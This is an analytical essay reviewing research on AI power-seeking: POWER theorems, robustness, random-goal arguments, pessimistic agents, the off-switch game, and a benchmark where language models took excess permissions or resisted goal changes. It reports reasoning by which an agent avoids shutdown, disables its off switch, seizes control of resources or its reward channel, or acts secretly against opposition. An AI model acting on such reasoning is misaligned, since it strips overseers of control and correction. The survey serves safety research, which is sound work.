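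Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4, and with n states it is n/(n + 1).

POWER resembles empowerment, but empowerment covers a fixed number of steps and doesn't account for the value of outcomes. Turner and colleagues show that two positions can have equal empowerment even though only one lets the agent choose its intermediate and later states separately. That position has higher POWER under most goals.

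### Why most goals favour the wider branch

To illustrate their main argument, suppose that each of the four roads in the running example instead leads to a different town, where the traveller will stay. Town A lies beyond the pass, and towns B, C and D lie beyond the junction. She cares only about where she ends up, and she values A, B, C and D at 9, 5, 3 and 1, so she should go by the pass.

Swapping the values of A and B puts the best town beyond the junction, so a traveller with these new values should go there instead. The same swap turns any set of values that favours the pass into one that favours the junction, and it never turns two different sets into the same one. So at least as many sets favour the junction as favour the pass. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to four towns, and the junction is the better choice in 18.

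Turner and colleagues generalise this in a proposition about keeping options open. They assume that everything the agent could do after a narrow choice has a counterpart among the things it could do after a wide one, once some pairs of states have swapped labels. They also assume that the agent can reach the states on these two branches only by making one of the two choices. Then, at every discount factor, the wide choice is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the narrow one. If the agent also can't return to its starting point after the narrow choice, the wide choice leads to more POWER in at least half of the rearrangements where the two differ in POWER.

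A related theorem shows that agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid a state they can never leave if other parts of the world offer more places to settle. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with one game-over screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score. By the same reasoning, most reward functions would lead an optimal agent to avoid being shut down.

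More POWER doesn't always make a choice better. In one small example, Turner and colleagues compare a position with a POWER of 3/4 to one with a POWER of 2/3. Moving to the position with less POWER is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the other position is a detour for most goals. Similarly, a traveller who already knows which town she wants has no reason to visit a crossroads that isn't on the way.

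### What the theorem assumes

In this theorem the goal varies, but the agent knows how its actions change the world. Outcomes can be random, as when a road is closed one day in ten, but the agent knows the correct probabilities. The argument for hedging instead requires a fixed goal and a model of the world that may be wrong.

The original example, in which all four roads lead to the same goal, shows how much this matters. Suppose that each road takes one step, that every road is open, and that the traveller stays at the goal once she arrives. With the same random rewards as before, the pass has a POWER of 0.5, and the junction has

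0.5 + (1 − γ)/4.

At γ = 0.99 this is 0.5025. The small difference arises because some goals reward being on a particular road, not because roads might close. Three roads to one destination add almost no POWER, however much they improve the traveller's chance of arriving when roads may be closed.

The two measures have the same mathematical form, since each is an average of a maximum. POWER averages over goals, and the junction's value averages over the possible states of the roads. They can coincide if the traveller knows what item she is looking for but not which town has it, and will find out when she reaches the pass or the junction. Moving the item from one town to another then has the same effect as changing her goal, so the position with more POWER is a good hedge. But this covers errors about where the item is, not errors about whether a road exists.

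So the theorem doesn't by itself show that having many routes protects an agent against errors in its model, and the success of such a hedge can't show that agents with different goals will seek the same things.

### Power as robustness

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that instrumental convergence is plausible because capable agents need plans that still work when conditions are unfavorable. In their example, two people are taking a bus to the airport, and one has money for a taxi. If the bus breaks down, only that person can still catch the flight. The money gives her power because it lets her change her plan.

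They call this goal-robust power, which means being well placed to reach a fixed goal in many different circumstances. Chess players seek it in the opening, when the opponent has too many possible replies for them to plan a specific series of moves to checkmate. They try to control the centre of the board, which will help them whatever the opponent does. Near the end, with few pieces left, a player can often work out the specific moves to checkmate.

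Levinstein and Rushing distinguish this from two other kinds of power. Resource-control power is the ability to control resources that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions. The President of the United States has a great deal of it. Goal-agnostic power is the ability to achieve many different goals, as judged by someone who doesn't know which goal the agent has. POWER measures goal-agnostic power.

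One asset can score very differently on the three measures. Being president gives someone enormous control over resources, but it hinders anyone who wants to play professional baseball or avoid the press. Most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would turn down the presidency. How robust a plan is also depends on the agent's abilities, since a car is of little use to a commuter who can't drive.

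In the running example, the junction gives the traveller more goal-robust power than the pass, provided she can see which roads are open, but it gives her no control over anyone else. She could also protect herself by buying the road from the pass and posting guards to keep it open, which would give her some resource-control power as well. Wanting a dependable route doesn't determine which method she will choose.

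### What robust planning requires

Levinstein and Rushing list four capacities that an agent needs to seek goal-robust power:

- It must be able to distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be.
- It must be able to judge the strengths and weaknesses of its plans. A traveller might try the train first because a taxi will still be available if the train fails, whereas setting off by taxi would rule out the train.
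- It must be able to work backwards from the goal to what has to be true for the goal to be reached.
- It must be able to break those conditions down further to find weak points. A bus and a taxi both depend on the traffic, while a train depends on the state of the track.

The last capacity would help an agent notice shared failures, such as a traffic jam that stops both the bus and the taxi.

Levinstein and Rushing think these capacities make dangerous power-seeking somewhat less likely, because an agent that works backwards from its goal will acquire only what its plan needs. They imagine an AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of π. It could turn all available matter into computers, but a rival AI or a cosmic disaster might destroy them. The AI might do better to spread hardy microbes that calculate π across the galaxy. Or it might make sure there is an economy that can keep producing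 and improving chips, instead of seizing chip factories.

These examples don't fully separate robustness from control. To make sure the economy kept producing its chips, an agent might need considerable influence over the people in it. Levinstein and Rushing also accept that a robust plan could involve taking over the world, for example if the AI saw humans as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a material that people also need. The more an agent's plans can fail because of other people's choices, the more it could gain by controlling those choices.

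They conclude that without knowing an AI's goal and its best means of reaching it, people should be agnostic about whether it would seek dangerous power. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced artificial general intelligence, one that surpasses humans in cognitive ability, will pursue power in a way that poses an existential threat to humanity. The chance of human extinction would also depend on whether the AI succeeded. They give no calculation for the 25% figure, so it is best read as a summary of their uncertainty.

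### When agents with unknown goals prefer more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much of the convergence claim still holds with fewer assumptions about what agents want. In this framework, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power in a position where it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

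Tarsney then considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has random goals. The probabilities of its possible goals treat all outcomes alike and rule out only indifference between all outcomes. The strength of the result depends on which of four meanings "larger" has.

| How position X is larger than position Y | What a random agent will do |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | More likely to choose X |
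| X extends Y's set of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose X |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more, after some outcomes swap labels | At least as likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's set in every direction after some outcomes swap labels | More likely to choose X |

The first two results are close to obvious, but they imply that if one position extends another in every direction, an agent that cares about outcomes at all will accept some small risk of disaster to reach it. The first result also helps explain why agents value free information. An agent can always ignore what it learns, so learning never removes a lottery from its set. Survival doesn't remove any either, if a living agent can produce whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing.

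The third result is weaker because extra options may not change any agent's choice. Suppose one choice leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another lets the agent pick either (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If A and B swap labels in the first choice, its lottery matches the first of these two, so the second choice offers the same thing plus an extra lottery. But the extra lottery only shifts probability from A to B, and agents that prefer B to A would have taken the second choice without it. Agents that prefer A to B still take the first, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

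These definitions capture the hedge only if the agent's model already includes a risk of closure. If the traveller's map shows every road as open, she can reach the goal with any probability from 0 to 1 from either the pass or the junction, since she can always decide to stop. Ignoring the points lost on the way, the two then give her equal power. If the map gives each road an independent 10% chance of being closed, her highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.9 from the pass and 0.999 from the junction, so the junction gives her more power. Once the points lost on the way are part of the outcome, neither set of lotteries contains the other. The junction's set is larger only after relabelling, which is the weakest of the four results.

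### Positions that power can't rank

Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will tend to choose. The proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the others equally likely. In the other, it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

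Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent that is easy to please values one at 0 and the other nine at 1. In the first position it can rule out the bad outcome and get 1 for certain, while in the second it can expect at most 11/12, or about 0.92. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0, so it can expect only 1/9, or about 0.11, in the first position and 0.25 in the second. The two agents prefer different positions, so an observer who doesn't know which kind is more common can't predict which position a random agent will choose.

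The main exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position can be better for any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and an agent with a good chance of gaining it might accept large losses or risks to get it. It might still decline if its prospects were already very good or if the attempt would require too much sacrifice. The convergence claim is therefore much more informative about agents that could come to dominate the world than about an agent among many strong rivals, for which seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

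Tarsney also leaves open the question of when one agent's power comes at another's expense. Suppose several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily go along with any topping the others suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has lost any. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power has to limit another's.

### From useful power to catastrophe

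In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that warnings about AI often conflate three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that this doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

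His first objection to Turner and colleagues is that their theorems don't support the conclusion they need, because the theorems are only about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. An agent could keep its options open without harming anyone, and it could use POWER, in their sense, to save whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Gallow, another philosopher, finds a bias towards choices that leave more plans open, but also a bias against plans that leave more to chance.

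Tarsney's exception is the best reply to this objection. An agent that could realistically gain near-absolute power would have a reason to pursue it further than agents usually pursue money or influence. But the reply applies only to agents in that position, and only if nothing else they care about outweighs the gain.

A second objection is that swapping rewards reveals little about what an actual agent will do, because an agent acts on the goal it has. Thorstad assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding more crimes to his options would increase the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one.

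Thorstad considers a more charitable reading in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). On this reading, the theorem is about designers, who could easily have given the agent a different goal. He quotes a later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, who speculate that changing the reward settings used in training would change the goals an AI learns. If so, most settings might produce agents that seek power. Thorstad answers that this needs a separate argument, because designers don't choose settings at random.

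Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this answer. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem doesn't show how hard it is, because it treats every rearrangement of the rewards alike. Tarsney likewise doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Counting goals is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how an agent came to have its goal, but the count matters less as evidence about the agent accumulates.

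### Who decides how many options there are?

A third objection is about how states are counted. Thorstad imagines replacing an AI's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The AI can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal for most reward functions.

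Thorstad sees two possible responses and thinks both weaken the argument. If AI systems would go to Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because one sheep is much like another, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what they will do, and we can't conclude that they will avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

The same problem arises with the four towns. With random rewards, the pass has a POWER of 0.5 and the junction 0.75. If the mapmaker divides town A into nine districts and lists each as a state, the pass's POWER rises to 0.9. The best final state now lies beyond the pass in 75% of cases, up from 25%, though the town hasn't changed. The extra entries reverse the ranking of the pass and the junction, which makes this error worse than counting one road twice because it is drawn as two lanes.

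Defenders of the theorem can reply that nobody is free to choose how to describe the states, because an agent's sensors, its controls and the way the world works determine which states it can tell apart. For example, it would be false to describe Pac-Man's game-over screen as a billion different states if the player always receives the same image. This reply rules out invented states, but a camera can record a billion slightly different images of the same empty room, and an agent may have no reason to prefer one to another.

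A more extreme redescription adds a complete record of the agent's past actions to every state. Different histories then always lead to different states, so the map becomes a tree. If the agent always has the same number of actions, and the record keeps growing even after the agent has lost all other influence, every state has the same POWER under independent random rewards, so keeping options open no longer has any advantage. Most reward functions on this tree are strange goals because they depend on the exact record of actions. The theorem is still correct for the tree, but "most goals" now refers to a different collection of goals.

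The best reply to the Dreamland objection is therefore to count only differences that the agent's goal might plausibly be about. The difference between being shut down and staying active would count, because it matters to many goals, but the difference between two ways of counting sheep would not. This preserves much of the intuition behind the theorem, but anyone who gives this reply has to grant Thorstad's main point, because the count now depends on assumptions about what agents are likely to want.

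### Options the agent is wrong about

A further problem is that an agent hedging against its own errors has to count its options using the model it doubts. Turner and colleagues give an example of an agent that doesn't know about some of its options. One branch leads to two final states that the agent can easily reach. The other leads to three, but two of those require the agent to find a single correct action among an astronomically large number. Under independent random rewards, the second branch has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But an agent that can reach only one of the three final states would average 1/2 there, so it does better on the first branch. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows, which rises as the agent learns.

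The opposite mistake can do more harm. Suppose the traveller's map shows towns B, C and D beyond the junction, but only B exists. She calculates a POWER of 0.75 for the junction and 0.5 for the pass. At the junction, she sets out for whichever of the three towns she would like best, and there is only a one in three chance that it is B. If she can't turn back, and ending up nowhere is worth 0, she can expect

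1/3 × 0.75 = 0.25,

which is half of what she would have got by taking the pass. If she can return to the junction without loss, she ends up in B and averages 0.5, the same as from the pass.

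## Does model uncertainty strengthen or weaken the pressure to acquire power?

An agent that doubts its model has a reason to want spare routes, and power can supply them, but more doubt does not always mean that the agent will want more power. In *Photons = Tokens*, a paper on the economics of AI, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) describe an agent whose actions change which states it can still reach, in a world with shocks that its model leaves out. An irreversible commitment shrinks the set of reachable states. They claim that keeping this set large becomes more valuable as the agent's current model becomes more likely to be wrong. This supports the link between doubt and wanting spare routes, but they give no proof, and the running example shows that the claim holds only up to a point.

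### How the junction's lead rises and falls

If each route closes independently with probability e, the junction's lead over the pass is 100(e − e³) − 5 points. The lead is positive only when e is between about 0.05 and 0.97, and it peaks at 33.5 points when e is about 0.58. If the traveller raises her estimate of e from 0.1 to 0.3, the lead grows from 4.9 points to 22.3, but if she raises it from 0.7 to 0.9, the lead falls from 30.7 to 12.1.

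A very doubtful traveller may do best to stay at home, which is worth 0 points. The value of the pass falls below 0 when e is above 0.9, and the value of the junction does so when e is above about 0.95.

With more roads leading on from the junction, its lead grows over a wider range of e. With ten roads, the lead would keep growing until e reached about 0.77. But if the junction's roads always close at the same time, it trails by 5 points whatever the value of e. So at ordinary levels of doubt, more doubt makes flexibility more valuable, as long as the routes don't all fail together.

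### Seizing the roads

Suppose the traveller has a third choice. For 12 points, she can try to seize control of all the routes, for instance by taking over the authority that opens and closes them. If she succeeds, she is certain to reach the goal. The attempt fails with probability f, and the authority then bars her from every road. Seizing the roads is therefore worth

100(1 − f) − 12 = 88 − 100f.

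If f is 0.02 whatever the state of the roads, seizing control is worth 86 points. That is more than the junction can ever be worth, and when e exceeds 0.04, it is also more than the pass is worth. A little doubt about the roads is then enough to make her seize control instead of choosing the pass.

But the ignorance that makes her map unreliable may also make her wrong about the authority. If f equals e, seizing is worth 88 − 100e, which is always 2 points less than the pass. The table also includes the case where f is half of e.

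| Closure rate e | Pass | Junction | Seizing, f = 0.02 | Seizing, f = e/2 | Seizing, f = e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 85 | 86 | 88 | 88 |
| 0.05 | 85 | 85.0 | 86 | 85.5 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 84.9 | 86 | 83 | 78 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 82.3 | 86 | 73 | 58 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 63.4 | 86 | 58 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 12.1 | 86 | 43 | −2 |

When f is half of e, seizing is the best choice if e is between 0.04 and 0.06 or above about 0.67. Between those ranges, the junction is better.

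The junction makes seizing control less attractive because it provides a good hedge without requiring control over anyone. At a closure rate of 0.1, seizing beats the pass if f is below 0.08, but it beats the junction only if f is below about 0.03. If one cause closes all three of the junction's roads together, the junction is worth only 75 points and the limit on f returns to 0.08. Shared failures among ordinary routes can therefore increase the pressure to seize control.

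A traveller who trusts her model completely assumes f and e are zero and takes the pass. One who doubts everything equally doesn't seize the roads either. A traveller is most drawn to power when she doubts the roads but trusts her plan for seizing them.

### Resources as all-purpose spares

Seizing the roads protects against one kind of problem, but money can pay for a guide, a ferry or new boots, so it protects against many. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power make an agent more effective at pursuing whatever ends it has, and so can count as power. Doubt about the model seems to strengthen the case for acquiring them, since an agent can spend money on a problem it never foresaw.

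In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a short inequality sets out when extra options are harmless. If Π₁ is the set of policies an agent can follow now, and Π₂ contains all of those and perhaps more, then

best value over Π₂ ≥ best value over Π₁.

Adding options can't lower the best expected value an agent could achieve, provided that the world model and the goal stay fixed and the old options keep their value and require no extra resources. But the new options may add nothing, and a trained agent may not use them well. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, can change the environment and may provoke a response that makes the resources less useful. An agent with a wrong model may also do worse with more options, because it may choose a new one that its model overrates.

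Doubt also gives an agent a better reason to hold a reserve than to accumulate without limit. Suppose that a traveller who finds the road from the pass closed can pay for a way round. The price is uncertain, with an exponential distribution and an average of 10 coins, and each coin she carries takes 0.1 points off her result. The best number of coins to carry is then

10 × ln(100e),

or 23 coins at a closure rate of 0.1 and 30 at a rate of 0.2. Doubling the closure rate raises her reserve by less than a third. The increase would be larger if she thought enormous prices were fairly likely, so doubt about the size of surprises can matter more than doubt about how often they happen.

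### Control as a way to reduce surprises

An agent can also make its model more accurate by changing the world to fit it. For example, a traveller who runs the roads authority no longer has to predict its decisions.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open can itself produce power-seeking, even when power brings no immediate reward. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world, weights each by how well it fits the evidence, and plans perfectly. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one offering many possible actions and the other few. An agent that cares only about that reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions.

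Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, and their mathematics supports a weaker conclusion. It concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions. An estimate of the agent's empowerment equals the true figure minus a penalty for the gap between those predictions and the best policy. Learning closes the gap and so raises the estimate to the true figure, but this doesn't show that the agent moves to places where its true empowerment is higher. The two-region example also doesn't require a separate drive for control, because an ordinary planner that looks further ahead would prefer the first region too if it offered better future strategies.

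Reducing uncertainty can conflict with keeping control. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes simulated agents rewarded for gaining information, for empowerment or for both, in a small world of ordinary floor, slippery ice and deadly lava. Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought only information discovered the most, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn to predict the ice. The agent that sought both explored most of the world and avoided uncontrollable places as soon as it recognised them.

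### When an agent is unsure of its goal

A more precise argument for the strengthening view comes from Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis. It considers an agent that doesn't know its true reward function. A human does know it, and at every step there is a fixed probability p that the human reveals it. Until then, the agent should act as if its reward in each state s were

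(1 − p) × average reward(s) + p × average optimal value(s),

where both averages are over the reward functions it might turn out to have. It should also replace its discount factor γ with (1 − p)γ. The average optimal value is higher in states with more POWER, so the agent balances reward now against its ability to pursue a range of goals later. A driver with no passenger faces a similar choice, and may wait where many likely customers are within easy reach.

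In the version of the running example where the four roads lead to four towns, the pass had a POWER of 0.5 and the junction 0.75. Suppose the traveller can wait at either place until she learns how much she values each town, and then has to go to one. At a discount factor of 0.9, the expression above becomes

average reward + 9p × POWER.

If waiting at the pass gives her 0.45 more reward per step, she should wait at the junction only if p is above 0.2. An agent that will never learn its true goal should maximise its average reward, however uncertain it is. In this model, POWER becomes valuable because the agent expects to learn its goal, and uncertainty alone isn't enough.

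Turner connects the theorem to attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. Under the theorem's assumptions, the right weight for this penalty is p/(1 − p). The weight shrinks to zero as p approaches zero, which agrees with the theorem, though Turner mistakenly writes in the thesis that it grows without limit.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so an agent can preserve its options without acquiring more power. The thesis compared an AUP agent with an ordinary one in two small simulated worlds, changing the goal after ten steps to one of 1,000 random reward functions. The AUP agent scored higher on 78% of the new goals in a world where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, and on 49% in a world where an agent could bump into a person, so the advantage depends on what an agent could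 damage.

The theorem doesn't cover doubt about the world model, because it assumes the agent knows what each action leads to. An agent that expects to learn which of several models is correct has a similar reason to keep its options open, but that isn't a reason to want control over other people.

Turner also warns that an agent maximising its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it. The theorem can't represent this danger because it assumes the human's message will arrive whatever the agent does.

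### Plans that leave more to chance

An attempt to gain power can itself be very uncertain. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that this makes it less attractive to an agent with random desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns each possible history of the world a desirability drawn independently from the same normal distribution. If P(W) is the probability that an act leads to history W, the spread of the act's expected utility across Sia's possible desires is proportional to

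‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²).

When Sia's desires are drawn at random, all acts have the same expected utility on average, but the spread around that average differs. The standard deviation is 1 for an act with a certain result and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely results. An act with a wider spread is more likely to come out either best or worst. If Sia chooses between one act with a certain result and two that each have four equally likely results of their own, she will prefer the certain act 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. If she has only two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either.

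If Sia can't predict how people would respond to a takeover, attempting one leaves more to chance. Gallow adds that improving her own intelligence may also leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. Doubt about her model could therefore make both plans less attractive, but only if it affects them more than it affects her other plans. If doubt halved ‖P‖ for every plan, her preferences would be as likely to favour each plan as before.

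Gallow also finds a bias in the opposite direction, towards acts that allow more choices later. In his example, Sia can take a prize today and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. With ten prizes in all, there is a 90% chance that she prefers one of the later ones, so she will probably wait.

A simple case combines the two biases. Suppose Sia can accept one certain result, or make an attempt that fails with probability f. If the attempt succeeds, she can choose among three other results, and if it fails, she gets a fifth. She will make the attempt 75% of the time if it can't fail, 64% of the time if f is 0.5, and about 52% of the time if f is 0.9. The bias towards choice is always the stronger of the two here, but its advantage almost disappears as failure becomes more likely.

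It wins partly because, when desires are random, failure is on average no worse than any other outcome. For an agent with a definite goal, failure usually is worse. The traveller gets only 38 points from trying to seize the roads if f is 0.5, so she should go by the pass or the junction unless the roads are very unreliable. Gallow has said he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a richer setting, where an agent can spend its early steps on technology and resources.

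He proves that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the one Sia prefers, but one objection is that this doesn't settle how she will begin. Nearly all the best plans could still start with acquiring resources, because there are so many ways to use them later. The objection is sound, and the bias towards choice that he describes is an example of this effect.

That bias also differs from a bias towards safety. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so she is likely to play despite a one in six chance of dying each time. A world without people might offer her fewer choices, since other agents often force decisions on her.

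### An agent that assumes the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design a theoretical agent that becomes more cautious when it doubts its model. It has a mentor, who can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the probability of every world model on its list, which may be infinite.
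2. It takes the most probable models in turn until together they cover more than a share β of its belief, for example 95%.
3. It finds the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over those models. Call that reward Y.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates the expected reward X of acting as that mentor would in that world.
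5. If X exceeds Y by more than a random positive margin, or if Y is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise, the agent follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's and the agent asks for help less and less often. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if heads earns 1 point and tails earns half a point, and the mentor picks heads or tails with equal probability, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

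Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w).

Here w is the agent's initial weight on the true world model. The proof uses a twin model that matches the true one until E happens and gives zero reward from then on, and c is the twin's initial weight divided by w. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their weights stays at c. If β is high enough, the twin remains in the set of models that the agent plans for. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks its mentor.

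If no agent has ever taken over the electricity grid, for example, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to do so, even if no one has told it that taking over the grid is bad. Cohen and Hutter derive the corollary that, with high probability, the agent doesn't regard causing an unprecedented event as useful for getting reward.

Pessimism alone wouldn't make an agent cautious about power. Suppose the traveller believes that each road's closure rate could be as high as 0.2, with independent closures, but is certain that f, the chance that seizing the roads fails, is 0.02. In the worst case, the junction is worth 84.2 points and seizing the roads is worth 86, so she would seize them. If she also considers a model in which every attempt to seize them fails, the worst case for seizing is −12, so she would choose the junction. Cohen and Hutter's agent is cautious about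 power because, for anything new it might do, its list of models includes one in which that action leads to disaster, so it can't doubt the roads while trusting its plan to seize them.

The same idea may discourage an agent from taking control of its own rewards. Suppose an operator types the agent's reward on a keyboard. The evidence fits both a model in which reward is whatever someone types and one in which reward is the operator's satisfaction. An agent that averages over its models might try seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both models seriously would expect little reward from seizing it, because that would not satisfy the operator. Cohen and Hutter present this argument informally and don't consider the matter settled.

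The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, the agent needs a β of 0.9999999 for the formula to guarantee 99% safety. If a long period under the mentor's control raises w to nearly 1, a β of 0.99999 is enough. An agent with a β of 0.95 would get no guarantee in either case.

Cohen and Hutter also offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, and their performance guarantee holds only as time goes to infinity. Under the theorem, the agent avoids good new events, such as building the first bridge across a river, as well as bad ones. The theorem gives less protection against gradual accumulation. If the mentor has often bought land, buying another field is not a new event, although owning more land than anyone ever has would be.

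### Opposition from others

People often resist an agent that tries to gain power over them. Suppose ten groups each have an independent 2% chance of stopping the traveller from seizing the roads. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18, so seizing is worth about 70 points. At a closure rate of 0.1, both the pass and the junction are better than seizing the roads. Gallow points out that merely having more options than others can cause resentment and competition.

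Other people's reactions are also hard to predict, and an agent usually has less experience of seizing power than of ordinary activities. Suppose the traveller estimates both e and f at 0.02. She allows only a 2% chance that she is badly wrong about the roads, because she has walked similar ones for years, but a 20% chance that she is badly wrong about taking over an authority, which she has never done. If being badly wrong means a failure rate of 0.5, her average figures are about 0.03 for e and 0.12 for f. The pass's advantage over seizing grows from 2 percentage points to nearly 11.

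This seems to be the best argument that doubt weakens the pressure to acquire power. It applies most strongly to drastic and unfamiliar attempts to gain power. Earning money and renting computers are familiar, and an agent can predict the results fairly well, so doubt about the rest of its model could still make it want more money and computers.

Opposition can also be a reason to gain power. If rivals might close the roads anyway, the traveller may want to take control of the roads first. An agent that expects resistance might act secretly or try to weaken its opponents beforehand. An agent that could realistically gain near-absolute power is again an exception, since success would end the opposition. Resistance also deters only agents that expect it. An agent whose model omits the resistance may try to gain power and fail, perhaps doing a lot of harm in the process.

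Doubt about the model can also reduce the appeal of power indirectly. An agent that responds by shortening its planning horizon gives less weight to power that is useful only later, and one that responds by planning for the worst case may give up options whose value is ambiguous.

### Leaving the off switch alone

Being able to avoid shutdown is a basic form of power. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents a simple model in which uncertainty gives a robot a reason not to take that power. The robot wants what the human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out an action without giving the human a say, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

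Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 50 points to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −50. Acting immediately is worth 10 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always makes the right decision, letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability h, it is worth

30 − 50h,

which is more than acting immediately as long as h is below 0.4. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 50 points, asking can't help, and any chance of human error makes it worse than acting.

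*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot can also block or cause its own shutdown. A well-designed robot should do neither, and should still pursue its task effectively when nobody is shutting it down.

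The robot in this game is uncertain about the human's goals. Uncertainty about the world can have the same effect if the human knows more than the robot and wants the same thing. A robot that isn't sure whether a bridge will hold should let someone who has inspected the bridge stop it from crossing. If their goals differ, the robot still benefits from what the human knows about the bridge, but the human might also stop it for reasons it doesn't share. It would then do best to get the information and disable the off switch. So uncertainty about the world isn't enough to make an agent accept human control.

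Turner's theorem and the off-switch game both concern an agent that is unsure of its goal. Turner's theorem gives the agent a reason to seek POWER, while the off-switch game gives it a reason to leave a human in control, because the agent learns differently in each. In Turner's model, the agent receives the human's message whatever it does, so it can prepare by keeping many options open. In the off-switch game, the agent benefits from what the human knows only if the human can still stop it. An agent that expects to lose its source of information by taking power therefore has a reason not to take it.

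### What experiments have measured

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied an agent's uncertainty about its world model and measured how many resources it then acquires. Such an experiment would have to vary uncertainty about the attempt to gain power separately from uncertainty about everything else, because the seizing example leads to opposite conclusions depending on whether f rises with e.

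The closest experiment measures power-seeking but varies factors other than model uncertainty. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven leading language models the job of administering a simulated Linux computer. The models worked through 2,800 tasks in runs of ten, and on every task they could take more permissions than they needed. For example, a model asked to create a user account that could only read certain files would count as seeking power if it also gave itself unrestricted access without a password.

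The researchers used other language models as judges, then corrected the results with human ratings because the judges tended to be too strict. The corrected rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5% for each model. When the researchers explicitly instructed a model to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so they probably didn't miss obvious cases in the main results. Resisting goal changes and exploiting loopholes in the tasks were more common than power-seeking.

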